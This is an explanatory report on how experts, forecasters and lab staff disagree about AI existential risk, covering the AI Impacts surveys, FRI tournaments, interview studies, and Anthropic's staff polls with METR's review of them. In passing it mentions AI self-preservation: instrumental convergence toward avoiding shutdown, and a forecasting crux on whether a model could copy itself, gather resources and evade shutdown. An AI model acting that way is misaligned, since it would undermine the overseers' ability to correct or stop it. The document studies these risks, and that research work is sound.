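Researchers have used surveys, interview studies and forecasting exercises to study views on the danger from AI. In a survey, many people answer the same question at once, which is not true of a collection of posts and interviews. Interview studies record people's reasons, and in forecasting exercises participants may argue with one another and then answer again. The results give some evidence on whether people close to the labs disagree less than people further away, and on whether disagreement shrinks when people share what they know.

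### What published researchers answer

AI Impacts, a research group on the future of AI, has run the largest of these surveys, in 2016, 2022, 2023 and 2024. It collected the latest answers in December 2024 but published them only in September 2026, according to Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026). For that survey, the group wrote to 19,874 researchers who had published in 2023 at one of five leading conferences or in the *Journal of Machine Learning Research*. About 10% (2,052 people) replied, and AI Impacts analysed 1,580 of the responses after removing those from people it had invited by mistake.

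The AI Impacts survey asked respondents for the probability that future AI advances will cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". The mean answer was 18.3% and the median 10%. The survey also used two other wordings, and across all three (1,489 answers) 51% of respondents gave a probability of at least 10% and 26% gave at least 25%. According to the quartiles Hanania reports, a quarter put it at 1% or lower. The first question sets no date and counts permanent disempowerment as well as extinction, so its mean of 18.3% is not directly comparable with Hubinger's figure.

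*Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (Kauk, 2026) reports that the same general question had a median answer of 5% and a mean of 16.2% in the 2023 round. The median therefore doubled in a year while the mean rose by only two points. The most likely reason is that people answer in round numbers. Few choose 7% or 8%, so the median can jump from 5% to 10% when a modest share of respondents make the same move. Researchers probably became more worried between the two rounds, but not twice as worried.

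The middle 90% of the 1,321 researchers' answers in 2023 ranged from 0% to 70%, and the standard deviation was 23 percentage points, so their typical error is at least 23 points whatever the truth is. Wording explains some of the scatter. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024), the full account of that round, reports that between 38% and 51% of respondents gave at least a 10% chance to an outcome as bad as extinction, depending on how AI Impacts phrased the question.

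Wording matters even more for timelines. *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023) reports that AI Impacts has kept its questions nearly identical since 2016, so the answers can be compared over time. Researchers estimate when there will be a 50% chance of high-level machine intelligence, meaning that machines can do every task better and more cheaply than people. Their estimate was 2061 in 2016, 2059 in 2022, 2047 in 2023 and 2042 in 2024. But when AI Impacts asked in 2024 when machines could take over every occupation, the 50% date was 2098. The two dates are 56 years apart, even though machines that can do every task better and more cheaply can presumably do every job. AI Impacts does not know why the difference is so large. If wording can change a research community's answers this much, some of the disagreement between individuals must also come from how they read the question.

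Low response rates are the most common complaint about these surveys. A reader who replied to Grace (2024), *Survey of 2,778 AI authors*, pointed out that only 15% had answered in 2023 and suggested that researchers who don't worry about AI may not have bothered to respond. Katja Grace, who has led all four rounds, replied to such critics in AI Impacts' *FAQ* that misunderstandings have led people to underestimate how robust the method is. But if the 90% who didn't respond in the latest round were half as likely as respondents to put the probability at 10% or higher, the share for everyone invited would be about 28%, not 51%. That would still be thousands of published researchers, so low response rates cast much more doubt on the exact figures than on the claim that serious worry is widespread.

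These surveys measure disagreement in the field around the labs, not directly among insiders. Publishing at a conference does not give researchers knowledge of unreleased models, and AI Impacts thinks frontier-lab researchers are probably underrepresented because their companies publish less and less at the venues it sampled. Splitting the answers between industry and academia would not solve the problem, since "industry" also includes people who build recommendation systems for shops.

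Between 1 and 9 October, after the September 2026 warnings, the news site Cybernews polled 103 people who had written or contributed to AI papers, including preprints (papers that have not yet passed peer review). More than four in ten gave at least a 10% chance to an AI catastrophe this century, according to Alliancy's *L'IA menace-t-elle l'humanité ?*. With 103 respondents, the margin of error is about ten points either way, so this result is compatible with AI Impacts' 51%. The public alarm does not seem to have changed researchers' estimates much, although the two surveys differ in wording and sample.

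Respondents to the Cybernews poll also disagreed about what AI can do now. Playtech.ro's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI* reports that 26.2% said AI can already improve itself with little human help, 21.4% expected this within two years, 35% thought it would take between three and 25 years, and 2.9% said it would never happen. People inside a lab can see how much the current model contributes to building the next one, so access should narrow this disagreement if people first agree on how much human help counts as "little".

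Concern about extinction also varies with whether researchers are asked about it directly. Portfolio mentions a study of more than 4,000 AI researchers in which only 3% named existential risk as their main concern when asked an open question. In the AI Impacts survey, 83% of respondents saw substantial or extreme cause for concern in AI making false information easier to spread, compared with 46% for a powerful AI with badly set goals. A researcher can put extinction at 10% and still worry mostly about fake videos, so a critic who quotes the 3% and an activist who quotes the 18% may be describing the same people.

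### Whether spread narrows near the labs

If insider access made people converge, the estimates of people with more access should be closer together. No survey has measured this, because none has a representative sample of lab staff to compare with other groups. The available comparisons are between groups that also differ in expertise, outlook and method.

| Group | Answers | Median | How far answers spread |
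|---|---|---|---|
| Published AI researchers, 2023 | 1,321 | 5% | Middle 90%: 0% to 70% |
| Published AI researchers, December 2024 | 1,489 | 10% | Middle half: 1% to 25% |
| People prominent in AI safety, before a summit in February 2026 | 59 | 25% | Mean of 34%, so some answers were far above the median |
| AI language models, November 2026 | 241 | 10% | Middle 90%: 3.5% to 15.8% |

All four rows concern extinction or a comparable loss of human power, though only the question put to the safety community had a deadline, 2100. The 59 people who answered it had thought about the danger far more than the typical conference author, and they gave much higher figures. But people who already considered the danger serious were more likely to make it their career, so the gap does not show that more thought leads people to recognize it.

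The language models agree most closely with one another. Kauk put AI Impacts' question five times to each of 241 models from 33 developers, and the standard deviation of their answers was a fifth of the human researchers'. About 18% of the models' explanations cited surveys, experts or forecasters, and Kauk concludes that the models are probably repeating an average of what people have written. Colleagues in a lab could likewise agree because they rely on the same sources.

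The pattern is clearer for the speed of progress, which people closer to the leading labs expect to be faster. The Forecasting Research Institute (FRI), a nonprofit that studies how to improve forecasts, runs a standing group of forecasters called the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel. Portfolio reports that the public expected less progress than the panel's experts in 71% of its forecasts. For example, the experts thought generative AI would assist with 18% of American working hours by 2030, while the public's median was 10%. The median expert expects much less progress than the heads of the leading labs do. This pattern could mean that insiders know more or that enthusiasts go to work at the labs.

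### Interviews on both sides of the divide

The best evidence on how people inside and outside the labs reason about the same subject comes from *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (Field, Douglas and Krueger, 2026). Field and colleagues invited 182 people and interviewed 25, for 40 to 60 minutes each, in August and September 2025. They asked about AI that does AI research and about an intelligence explosion, in which each generation of AI builds a better one, faster each time, until people are no longer needed.

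Seven of the 25 interviewees worked at a frontier lab, which the study defines as OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta or xAI. Four had previously worked at one, nine were academics (five of them PhD students), three worked elsewhere in industry and two worked at nonprofits. The interviewers found seven people through papers on the subject, eight through conference workshops and ten through personal contacts or recommendations from other interviewees. To find dissenters, they asked interviewees to suggest people they disagreed with. The sample may still lean towards people who take the subject seriously, because some of the contacts came from the programme that funded the study, which trains people to work on AI safety.

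The interviewees agreed on much. Twenty of the 25 called automating AI research one of the most severe and urgent AI risks, mostly because it would speed up every other danger. Seventeen described the same path from coding assistants to systems that do research on their own. Only two clearly dismissed the idea that AI could recursively improve itself.

Respondents disagreed about whether existing methods are enough for further AI progress. Most of the lab researchers thought they were, with steady improvements. Academics' answers varied more, and several saw major obstacles that would require new ideas. A PhD student doubted that language models could produce research that changes a whole field, partly because even experts can't recognise such ideas in advance. Academics were also more sceptical of explosive growth, and people who had left a frontier lab were split on it.

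With so few people, the divide could be partly chance. If six of the seven lab researchers and four of the nine academics had thought the path clear, luck alone would produce a gap at least that large in the same direction about one time in eight. Field coded the interview themes alone, and he and his colleagues used Claude, Anthropic's model, to sort the interviewees' positions for the charts. The paper's counts also vary. In the abstract, 17 of 25 expect labs to keep their best research systems increasingly for internal use, but in the main text it is half of the 20 who addressed the question clearly. The broad contrast between lab researchers and academics is believable, but its size is uncertain.

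Lab researchers also disagreed among themselves. One said he could not imagine what would follow once a system was improving itself quickly, and called this point an event horizon. Another expected gradual change and criticised the "all or nothing view" that one day somebody will suddenly make self-improvement work. One thought labs would gain more by selling their best systems to companies that know other industries than by keeping them for research. Others expected secrecy, because computing power is scarce and rivals could learn from anything a lab releases.

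Participants were also divided over red lines, limits that should trigger a large response from developers or governments. One lab researcher argued that AI might pass a threshold such as automated research without major consequences, in which case a ban would have delayed progress by years for nothing. Another thought that verifying compliance would be "a nightmare". A former lab researcher called red lines the dumbest possible supervisor but the most trustworthy. Almost everyone, inside and outside the labs, favoured more openness about what companies are doing. This shared preference is more useful to a government than the dispute over intelligence explosions, because it doesn't depend on which side is right.

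### Better evidence, workplace culture or hiring

Field and colleagues' interviewees offered three kinds of explanation for the divide, and each has a different consequence for deference.

The first possible explanation is that lab researchers have better evidence than outsiders. A former lab researcher said that people inside the labs remember what models could do two and four years earlier, and remember the arguments about limits that turned out to be false. A current lab researcher found it ironic that academics seemed less well informed than many members of the public. If better evidence is the main cause of the disagreement, outsiders should move towards the insiders' view.

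Workplace culture could produce the same divide even if both groups had the same evidence. Lab researchers said their leaders encourage discussion of self-improving AI. Academics described a culture that rewards criticism, where anyone who raises the subject risks "being derided for being a bit of a crackpot". Decades of broken promises about AI help explain that caution. Each group may therefore underrate some possibilities, since academics have a reason to keep quiet about an intelligence explosion and lab employees may find it awkward to keep doubting one.

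The third explanation is hiring. Interviewees mentioned that "deep believers" tend to leave academia for the labs. If 30% of all researchers thought the path to automated research was clear, and they were five times as likely as the others to join a lab, then 68% of the people who joined would think so before seeing any unreleased models. Sceptics added that labs depend on investors and so have a motive to exaggerate.

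Former insiders offer a partial test of whether culture or hiring explains some of the consensus among current staff, because they saw what insiders see until they left but no longer work in the same culture. Their mixed views fit that explanation, but four people are far too few to settle it, and doubters may be more likely to leave, as Irving suspects. One interviewee, a professor from China, said that Chinese AI companies care about applications and don't think about AI taking over the world. If this one professor's impression is accurate, people with access to advanced models can remain unconcerned about an intelligence explosion when their workplace doesn't encourage the thought.

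Forecasts whose dates have passed are a better test of whether the labs have better evidence. In *AI wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Todd (2026) scored 18 months of predictions about AI progress, including his own. Superforecasters and the public underestimated the pace of progress most, AI experts underestimated it less, and the leaders of AI companies slightly overestimated it. Readers would have done well to expect what the leaders predicted for the next six months to happen within six to 18 months. The groups closer to the labs were more accurate, which supports partial deference to insiders about what AI will be able to do next.

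Todd had predicted rapid progress, so he is not a neutral judge, though he rates his own forecasts as too slow. A more serious problem is that anyone who always predicts fast progress will look good when progress is fast. Outsiders could tell knowledge from enthusiasm if lab leaders also correctly forecast a slowdown, but there was no chance to see that in these 18 months.

### Whether hearing the arguments is enough

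Experts may also disagree because some have never encountered the arguments for AI risk. Severin Field's *Why Do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) reports a survey of 111 AI experts, who fell into two groups. One saw AI as a tool that people can control, and the other saw it as an agent that people might not be able to control. Most (78%) agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, but only 21% had heard of instrumental convergence, the idea that systems with very different goals would tend to pursue the same subgoals, such as avoiding shutdown. The least concerned experts were also the least familiar with such ideas.

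This could mean that people become worried when they learn the arguments, or that people who are already worried go looking for them. Surveying people before and after an event can separate these explanations, which a single survey cannot do. In March 2026 Nate Soares, who heads the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit known for its warnings about AI, gave a 13-minute talk at Harvard on the case that advanced AI threatens extinction. The physicist Greg Kestin then put objections to him for about 35 minutes. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026) compares the answers 89 audience members gave before and after the event.

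The audience's median estimate, assuming companies develop AI without much outside interference, rose from the 40–60% band to the 60–80% band. Of the 15 people who had heard only a little about the subject, nine raised their estimate and none lowered it. About a fifth of the 32 who had heard a great deal raised theirs. None of the ten self-described experts did, and two lowered theirs. People at every level of familiarity had started with similar views, and the event created a gap between them. Hearing one side's best case can therefore move the views of newcomers and experts further apart.

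These people chose to attend a talk about the end of humanity, and calling themselves experts in an anonymous poll is weak evidence that they were. Soares also co-wrote the study of his own talk. Still, the result suggests that people are persuaded by arguments mainly the first time they hear them. Most insiders have heard these arguments many times, so repeating them is unlikely to produce agreement inside the labs.

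### A tournament of persuasion

The Forecasting Research Institute (FRI) has run the most thorough tests of whether longer debate reduces disagreement. *Forecasting Existential Risks* (Karger et al., 2023) describes the first, the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament. It ran from June to October 2022, with 89 superforecasters and 80 experts on AI, nuclear war, biological threats or threats to humanity in general.

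The tournament had four stages. Participants first made their forecasts alone, then joined teams of only superforecasters or only experts. The organisers later merged these teams so that the two groups had to discuss their differences. Finally, each team read another team's written reasoning. Participants could revise their forecasts throughout. They could win money for accuracy on short-term questions and for good explanations. Questions about 2100 will be settled too late to reward accuracy, so for those the organisers rewarded participants for predicting others' forecasts.

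Superforecasters' final median estimate of the chance that AI causes human extinction by 2100 was 0.38%, and the AI experts' was 3%. For an AI catastrophe that kills more than a tenth of humanity within five years, the medians were 2.13% and 12%. Excluding the seven people who answered exactly zero, the middle 90% of individual extinction estimates from superforecasters and experts ranged from about one in a million to 37%.

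Months of debate hardly reduced the disagreement, which was wider about AI than about any other threat. Karger and colleagues called it a puzzle that rational people with a financial incentive to persuade one another had written millions of words without converging. Because the participants exchanged both their estimates and their reasons, Aumann's theorem suggests that their remaining disagreement came mostly from different starting beliefs and different views of how much weight each kind of reason deserved.

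The tournament does not test the effect of access to inside information, because participants mainly discussed public information. The organisers also recruited experts partly through organisations that work on existential risk, and the tournament ended a month before OpenAI released ChatGPT. It can show that experts and skilled forecasters reached very different estimates, and that discussion alone did not bring them together.

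### Checking the short-term forecasts

*Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* (FRI, 2025) scored forecasts on the tournament questions that had been resolved by then. Both groups had underestimated AI progress. Superforecasters had given a 2.3% chance that an AI would reach gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, and experts 8.6%. AI systems reached it in July 2025. Across four measures of AI progress, superforecasters had assigned an average probability of 9.7% to the actual outcomes, and experts 24.6%.

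The more worried group had the better short-term record on AI. Across all resolved questions, including those on other subjects, FRI found no significant difference in accuracy between the two groups. It also found no clear link between a person's short-term accuracy and their view of the long-term danger. The most accurate forecasters included both worried and unworried people, so identifying them would not have given a reader a single figure for 2100 to adopt.

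This weakens the case for judging insiders' risk estimates by their forecasts of capability. The short-term record should lower confidence in superforecasters' AI timelines, but it should lower confidence in their 0.38% risk estimate only to the extent that the estimate depends on slow AI progress.

### Pairing the worried with the sceptical

Because the tournament had not explained the disagreement, FRI organised a smaller project in the spring of 2023 to look for its source. The project was an adversarial collaboration, in which people who disagree work together on a test that both sides accept. Josh Rosenberg and colleagues describe it in *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* (2024). The participants were 11 "concerned" experts and 11 sceptics, who were mainly superforecasters. Over eight weeks, each participant spent tens of hours reading material the other side recommended, writing to other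 participants and meeting in video calls.

Over weeks of direct argument, the concerned group's median probability of an existential catastrophe caused by AI by 2100 fell from 25% to 20%, and the sceptics' rose from 0.10% to 0.12%. The two medians still differed by a factor of more than 160. An existential catastrophe here means extinction or another permanent ruin of humanity's prospects.

The project ruled out some explanations for the disagreement. Participants had engaged with the other side's case and could state it. Both groups also expected powerful AI to arrive, putting the chance that AI would surpass people at all cognitive tasks by 2100 at around 90%. Their forecasts for the next thousand years were fairly close too. The sceptics gave a 30% chance, and the concerned group 40%, that AI would have severe effects such as extinction, a collapse in population or widespread misery. Much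 of the disagreement was therefore about how quickly things could go wrong and whether people would have time to respond.

The groups also disagreed about the burden of proof. Sceptics tended to regard extinction as an extraordinary claim that needed strong evidence, and they expected change to come slowly enough for people to correct mistakes. The concerned group thought that building something more capable than people was dangerous enough that the sceptics should have to explain why it would go well. Test results can't easily settle the dispute, because each side judges the same result by its own standard.

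Rosenberg and colleagues then asked participants for cruxes, meaning questions that would be answered by 2030 and whose answers would change a person's estimate for 2100. One of the best they found was whether an independent body such as METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, would conclude that a model could copy itself, gather resources and avoid being shut down. They expected the answer to narrow the 20-point gap by only about one percentage point.

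An invented example shows how a good question can do little to settle a disagreement, and how the answer can even widen it. A concerned forecaster at 20% thinks there is a 40% chance that testers will find the ability. She would move to 29% if they do and 14% if they don't. A sceptic at about 0.1% thinks there is a 5% chance, and would move to 2% if they do and 0.02% if they don't. The gap between them, now about 20 points, would shrink to 14 if testers don't find the ability but grow to 27 if they do, even though both forecasters would then be more worried.

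Insiders see results of this kind first, so they may get earlier warning than outsiders without agreeing more with each other. The collaboration also suggests how outsiders could use insiders' disagreement. An official who knows in advance that a particular test result would raise one insider's estimate from 20% to 29% and another's from 0.1% to 2% can plan for that result without first deciding which insider is right.

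### The same event, read in opposite ways

In the Forecasting Research Institute's 2026 study *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*, shared evidence did not settle a dispute over when governments would restrict powerful models before release. All the forecasters knew that Anthropic had chosen to withhold its Mythos model from general release. Those who expected early restrictions took this as a sign that models had become dangerously capable, and pointed to powers under the EU's AI Act that took effect in August 2026. Those who expected later restrictions argued that voluntary restraint by companies gives governments less need to act, and that governments usually regulate how people use a product.

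Suppose two forecasters both think there is a 20% chance of a restriction within a year. One thinks Anthropic's decision is three times as likely if a restriction is coming as if it is not, and raises the estimate to 43%. The other thinks the decision is half as likely if a restriction is coming, and lowers the estimate to 11%. They now disagree because they interpret the same news differently, though both did the arithmetic correctly. Irving and Amodei may disagree partly for this reason.

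On another question in the same exercise, the median expert and the median superforecaster both expected the number of authoritarian states among the world's ten largest economies to stay at about two by 2040. Experts thought there was roughly a 25% chance that two more of the eight largest democracies would become authoritarian if AI progressed rapidly. The two groups agreed more readily here than about extinction, perhaps because forecasters can consult the long histories of political regimes.

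### Looking for a sample of lab staff

In 2021 Rob Bensinger of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute sent two questions to about 117 people who worked on long-term AI safety, including some at OpenAI and DeepMind, and 44 answered. Their median estimate was a 30% chance that the future would turn out drastically worse than it could have because AI systems did not do what the people deploying them intended. Individual estimates ranged from close to zero to near certainty, although all the respondents worked in the same small field. Too few people answered from any one organisation to compare labs, and Bensinger surveyed only people who already worked on the problem.

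Field and colleagues interviewed 11 current and former lab researchers, a more recent and more varied group, but the interviewees answered open questions and did not give comparable risk estimates. FRI asks precise questions and records the answers over time, but it compares experts with lab leaders using the leaders' public statements, in which they may have reasons to sound confident. AI Impacts surveys many people, but few of them work inside the labs.

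A survey that isolated the effect of access would have to follow the same people over time. A lab could ask new employees for their estimates before they start, after a year and when they leave, and ask the same questions of outside testers who receive the same models but don't work at the lab. If the two groups' estimates already differed before the employees started, hiring would explain the difference. If only the employees changed their minds, the likelier cause would be culture, or else some access that the testers lacked. If both groups moved in the same direction after seeing the models, people without access would have a good reason to defer to them.

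No lab has published anything like this, but some companies ask their own researchers to judge a new model before release, then report the answers in the model's safety documents. Those polls are small and the employer runs them, but the respondents have worked with the same model.

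## Conflicting judgments about the same model or the same lab

Anthropic publishes some of these polls in its system cards, the safety documents it releases with new models. The polls come closer than any of the surveys above to comparing people with equal access. In February 2026, the company relied mainly on one of them to decide whether a model had crossed a danger threshold, which gave the 16 employees polled an unusual amount of influence.

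### Could it replace a junior colleague?

At that time, Anthropic's safety policy set a threshold for AI that does AI research. A model would cross it if it could fully automate the work of an entry-level remote researcher. Anthropic feared that such a model might speed up progress until the company's methods of assessing and limiting risk stopped working.

Anthropic had used automated research tasks to rule out that a model could replace an entry-level researcher, since a model that failed them could hardly do the job. But Claude Opus 4.6 passed most of them. Anthropic writes in the model's *System Card* (2026) that its decision therefore rested mainly on a poll of 16 technical staff. The company asked them whether three months of work on tools and scaffolding (the software that manages a model's instructions and memory) would more likely than not turn Opus 4.6 into a drop-in replacement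 for an entry-level researcher.

Eleven thought this unlikely, three thought it likely, and two said the model could already do the job. Some of these last five had given other answers that conflicted with this, for example that the model probably could not handle a week-long task even with human help. Anthropic contacted all five and concluded that each had either been thinking of an easier or different threshold or become more pessimistic on reflection. It reported that none of the 16 believed the model met the threshold.

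Anthropic polled 18 people about its next frontier model, Claude Mythos Preview. One thought it was already a replacement, and four gave it a 50% chance of becoming one within three months. Anthropic suspected that these numbers would fall after a clarifying conversation, as the numbers for Opus 4.6 had, but it did not hold one.

| Model | People asked | Already a replacement | Likely, or even odds, within three months | Neither | What Anthropic did about the minority |
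|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 16 | 2 | 3 | 11 | Contacted all five, then reported 0 of 16 |
| Claude Mythos Preview | 18 | 1 | 4 | 13 | Reported the split and predicted that it would shrink |
| Claude Opus 5 | No poll reported | – | – | – | – |

The AI research section of Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5, released in July, contains no staff poll. The company relied on its experience using the model daily and on internal measures of research speed, only some of which it publishes. Earlier polls had serious faults, but they showed that some staff disagreed, and without one, readers of the July card can't tell whether anyone did.

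### An outside reviewer's verdict

The testing nonprofit METR saw much more of the first poll than other outsiders did. It reviewed part of a February 2026 Risk Report in which Anthropic argued that Opus 4.6 posed very little risk of causing a catastrophe by automating research in any field. From March, a small METR team could read the poll's questions, summaries of the follow-up conversations, an internal review of the report and some of Anthropic's internal monitoring results, and could discuss this material with Anthropic staff.

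METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) agrees that the risk was very low but finds Anthropic's evidence inadequate. METR would probably have disagreed based on the original report alone, but it was persuaded by its own tests of Opus 4.6 and by months of public use without a credible report that the model had substantially automated any risky field of research.

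METR's most serious complaint about the poll was that the lowest answer was "Unlikely within 3 mo (<50% chance)". The poll would record unanimous agreement that replacement was unlikely whether everyone at a company put the chance at 1% or at 45%, though a 45% chance would be alarming. METR recommended adding an option such as "below 1%", or letting people write any percentage.

The poll's wording may also have nudged staff towards answers that made the model look less capable, according to METR. Staff read in the title and opening line that the poll would help rule the next safety level in or out, and the key question came under a heading about capabilities that "we don't expect to see" in the next three months.

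METR also worried that Anthropic had followed up only with people whose answers implied more risk. Even if they put no pressure on anyone, such follow-ups correct mistakes in only one direction. Suppose 100 employees answer, of whom 20 really think replacement is likely, and one in ten of each group ticks the wrong box. The company records 26 "likely" answers. If it questions only those 26 people, it corrects eight mistakes and ends up with 18. Questioning everyone would give the true figure of 20. The bias in this example is small, and METR had no reason to think that the conversations put strong pressure on anyone, though it saw only summaries of them.

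The review also found that one of the five dissenters had never directly answered the question in the follow-up, which readers of the system card could not have known, although Anthropic thought this person "was clearly answering something different" in the poll. An accurate summary would have been that 15 participants put the chance below 50% and one did not answer directly. METR dropped the point from its updated review because Anthropic was expected to correct the summary in its Risk Report.

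A sample of 16 would be weak evidence even with perfect wording. If one in six of the company's researchers thought the model met the threshold, a random sample of 16 would include none of them about 5% of the time.

METR's independence was limited by a nondisclosure agreement and by Anthropic's power to veto publication, a power METR wants removed from future reviews. Such vetoes can make readers think better of companies than the reviewers did. If reviewers wrote 100 reviews, 30 of them harsh, and companies blocked half of the harsh ones, readers would see 15 harsh reviews out of 85, or 18%. Anthropic allowed METR's critical review to appear and removed nothing from it, which makes the review more credible.

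In *Claude Opus 4.6*, the blogger Zvi reached nearly the same verdict without METR's access. He thought Anthropic was right to release the model under its existing safeguards, but that its process was breaking down and would not reliably give the right answer for Opus 5. Access helped METR find specific faults that Zvi could not have seen, but it doesn't seem to have been necessary for judging whether the conclusion was right or the evidence for it was strong.

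### What five dissenters can show

Anthropic described the results of the Mythos Preview staff poll as consistent with the model not being a drop-in replacement for a junior researcher. Zvi, in *Claude Mythos the System Card*, objected that this was the wrong test, because the same results also seem consistent with the model being a drop-in replacement. Whether he is right depends on how staff would answer if a model could replace a junior researcher.

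If the four people who gave even odds count as dissenters, five of 18 dissented. The following estimates assume that all 18 answered independently and that 10% of staff would mistake a model for a replacement when it was not one. If 60% would recognise a real replacement, a split of five to 13 is about five times as likely when the model is not a replacement as when it is. But if people are slow to accept that a machine can do their colleagues' work, and only 35% would recognise a real replacement, the same split is nearly eight times as likely when the model is a replacement as when it is not.

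So the poll could support either conclusion. Anthropic had written in February that it would expect many staff, in most or all areas of its research, to say yes about a model that crossed the threshold. That reasonable expectation is closer to the 60% assumption, but the company never set a number in advance. Committing to a figure, such as treating the threshold as crossed if a third said yes, would have made the poll a test that the model could fail.

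The share of initial dissenters was also nearly the same in the two polls, 31% and 28%, although Mythos Preview was a much stronger model. This may be chance, since the samples were tiny and the wording differed slightly. People may also be comparing each new model with expectations that rise as models improve.

### How far AI already speeds up AI research

Staff disagree even more about how much AI helps them. Those who used Opus 4.6 estimated that it raised their productivity by between 30% and 700%, with a median of 100%.

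Some of this spread must be real, because a model can be a great help with one job and nearly useless for another. Some of it is probably error. METR doubts that people can judge how AI affects their work, because of its own randomized trials. In a trial with the AI tools of early 2025, experienced programmers thought the tools had made them about 20% faster, when they had taken 19% longer. Later tools are much better, so programmers in 2026 may well be faster, but that doesn't show that they estimate the effect more accurately.

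The geometric mean of the estimates for Mythos Preview was about four times the productivity of working without AI. Anthropic nevertheless concluded that its overall progress was less than twice as fast. Researchers also need computing power to test promising ideas at scale, and AI assistance does not give them more of it.

Anthropic does not publish the formula it used, but its figures allow a rough reconstruction. Suppose the overall speed of progress equals productivity raised to some power e, which measures how strongly progress depends on researchers' output. Anthropic says that doubling this speed would take a productivity gain roughly ten times larger than the fourfold gain it saw, or about 40 times. If 40 to the power e is 2, then e is about 0.19, and a fourfold gain in productivity makes overall progress about 1.3 times as fast.

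By the same formula, the eightfold gain claimed by one Opus 4.6 user would speed up progress by 48%, and the 1.3-fold gain would speed it up by 5%. The disagreement between individuals therefore matters much less for overall progress than it first seems. But this conclusion depends on e. If e were 0.5, a fourfold gain would double the speed of progress, and Mythos Preview would have reached the threshold Anthropic was watching for. Outsiders cannot check the value of e, and insiders may disagree about it too.

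Anthropic also measured acceleration by combining many benchmarks into one score. The score was recently rising at between 1.86 and 4.3 times its earlier rate, depending on which of three models the company treated as the turning point.

Anthropic gave four reasons for thinking that AI had not doubled the speed of its research, and they are not equally strong:

- Staff who worked on the advances behind the bend said they had made them without significant help from AI. The company calls this its most direct evidence and also the evidence it can least substantiate in public, because the details are sensitive. It gave external reviewers more detail.
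- The trend up to Mythos Preview reflects the help of earlier models, so it does not show what Mythos Preview itself will contribute. This is true, but it doesn't count against an acceleration to come.
- Productivity gains turn into progress at a discount. The size of the discount is an estimate.
- Several early claims that Mythos Preview had made a major research contribution on its own turned out to be smaller or different when the company checked them. Anthropic admits that it checked only the positive claims, so it could have missed contributions that nobody had claimed.

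The later models allow a partial check on the second reason. Opus 5 scored above the trend from before Mythos Preview but about level with Mythos 5, and Anthropic saw no sign of further acceleration. The company added that AI helped most with carrying out engineering work and less with research judgment. In September, it reported in its system card for Claude Mythos 5.1 that it had again not observed AI causing a sustained doubling of its progress.

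| Figure | What it measures |
|---|---|
| 1.3 to 8 times | Individual employees' sense of their own output with Opus 4.6 |
| About 4 times | Average sense of output with Mythos Preview |
| 1.86 to 4.3 times | How much faster benchmark scores rose than before, whatever the cause |
| Below 2 times | Estimated speed of Anthropic's whole research effort with Mythos Preview |
| No sustained doubling | The part of the speed-up that AI caused, for Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 |

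These figures don't contradict one another. Hubinger said in September that AI systems were starting to build their successors faster than Anthropic had expected. That is also compatible with the last row, because he was comparing progress with a forecast, while the company was comparing it with a fixed threshold. A 50% speed-up could be surprising and still fall well short of a doubling.

The one real conflict was between Anthropic and METR. In February Anthropic argued that the danger was low because Opus 4.6 could not fully automate research. METR replied that AI could speed up progress enormously before that point, for instance by doing all the engineering, running all the experiments and analysing the results while people only chose the direction. It was "uncertain" whether ruling out full automation was enough. By July Anthropic had changed its policy so that a model would cross the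 threshold if it could replace the company's entire research staff at a competitive cost, or if automation dramatically accelerated progress. More access would not have resolved this disagreement, because it was about whether full automation was the right test.

### Several verdicts on one model

Even a single test can support opposite conclusions. One of Anthropic's research tasks asks a model to speed up a piece of low-level code, and a 300-fold speed-up represents about 40 hours of an expert's work. Opus 4.6 reached 190-fold at best with the company's standard scaffolding and 427-fold with an experimental version, so whether it appeared to exceed 40 hours of expert work depended on which scaffolding the tester used. Anthropic took the difference to mean that current tools might be holding the model back.

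Two tests can also rank the same models differently. Opus 5 scored 162.1 on Anthropic's combined score and Mythos 5 scored 161.3, a difference well within the margin of error. Anthropic also gave each model 24 hours and $10,000 to run a protein-design project from start to finish. Mythos 5 delivered all 30 designs the project called for. An early version of Opus 5 tried twice, delivering 17 unranked designs the first time and none the second, when it went silent for the last eight hours. According to Anthropic, it kept getting stuck checking its own work. Though few, these three runs helped persuade the company that Opus 5 was less dangerous than Mythos 5 in biology, despite their similar test scores.

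Specialists also disagree about the same model. Anthropic asked outside experts in chemical and biological defence to plan catastrophic scenarios with the help of Mythos 5.1, then rate how much it had helped on a scale from 0 (no more than a textbook or a simple web search) to 4 (a world-leading expert). Two chemistry experts compared it to a knowledgeable specialist, which is a 3 on the scale. A third found it a very weak assistant and gave it a 0, so the three ratings average 2, a score that none of them gave.

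The experts used the same model, but each worked on their own scenario and asked their own questions. Anthropic also observed that the model's early plans were too optimistic, that it readily revised them when challenged, and that errors usually went uncorrected when the user did not know how to challenge it. If that explains why the experts' judgments differed, the third chemist may have noticed faults that the other two missed, or may have asked worse questions. An outsider would need to read the transcripts to find out.

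Sometimes one organisation gives two verdicts that sound contradictory. Anthropic called Mythos Preview both the best-aligned model it had released, by a significant margin, and the one that probably posed the greatest alignment-related risk. It compared the model to an experienced mountain guide, who is more careful than a novice but leads clients up more dangerous climbs. An employee asked whether the model is safer could truthfully say yes, thinking of its behaviour, or no, thinking of the harm it could do.

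### Unequal access inside a company

Colleagues at the same lab have different experience with its models, which may affect their judgments. Anthropic's earlier polls had focused on staff who used its models most. For Opus 4.6 it added people from general research and from infrastructure and maintenance, and the productivity estimates came out lower. Anthropic explained that heavy users might give a distorted picture because their work could be unusually easy to automate, but that people with little experience of a model can hardly have an informed opinion about it. METR asked Anthropic to describe in future polls what access the participants had and for how long.

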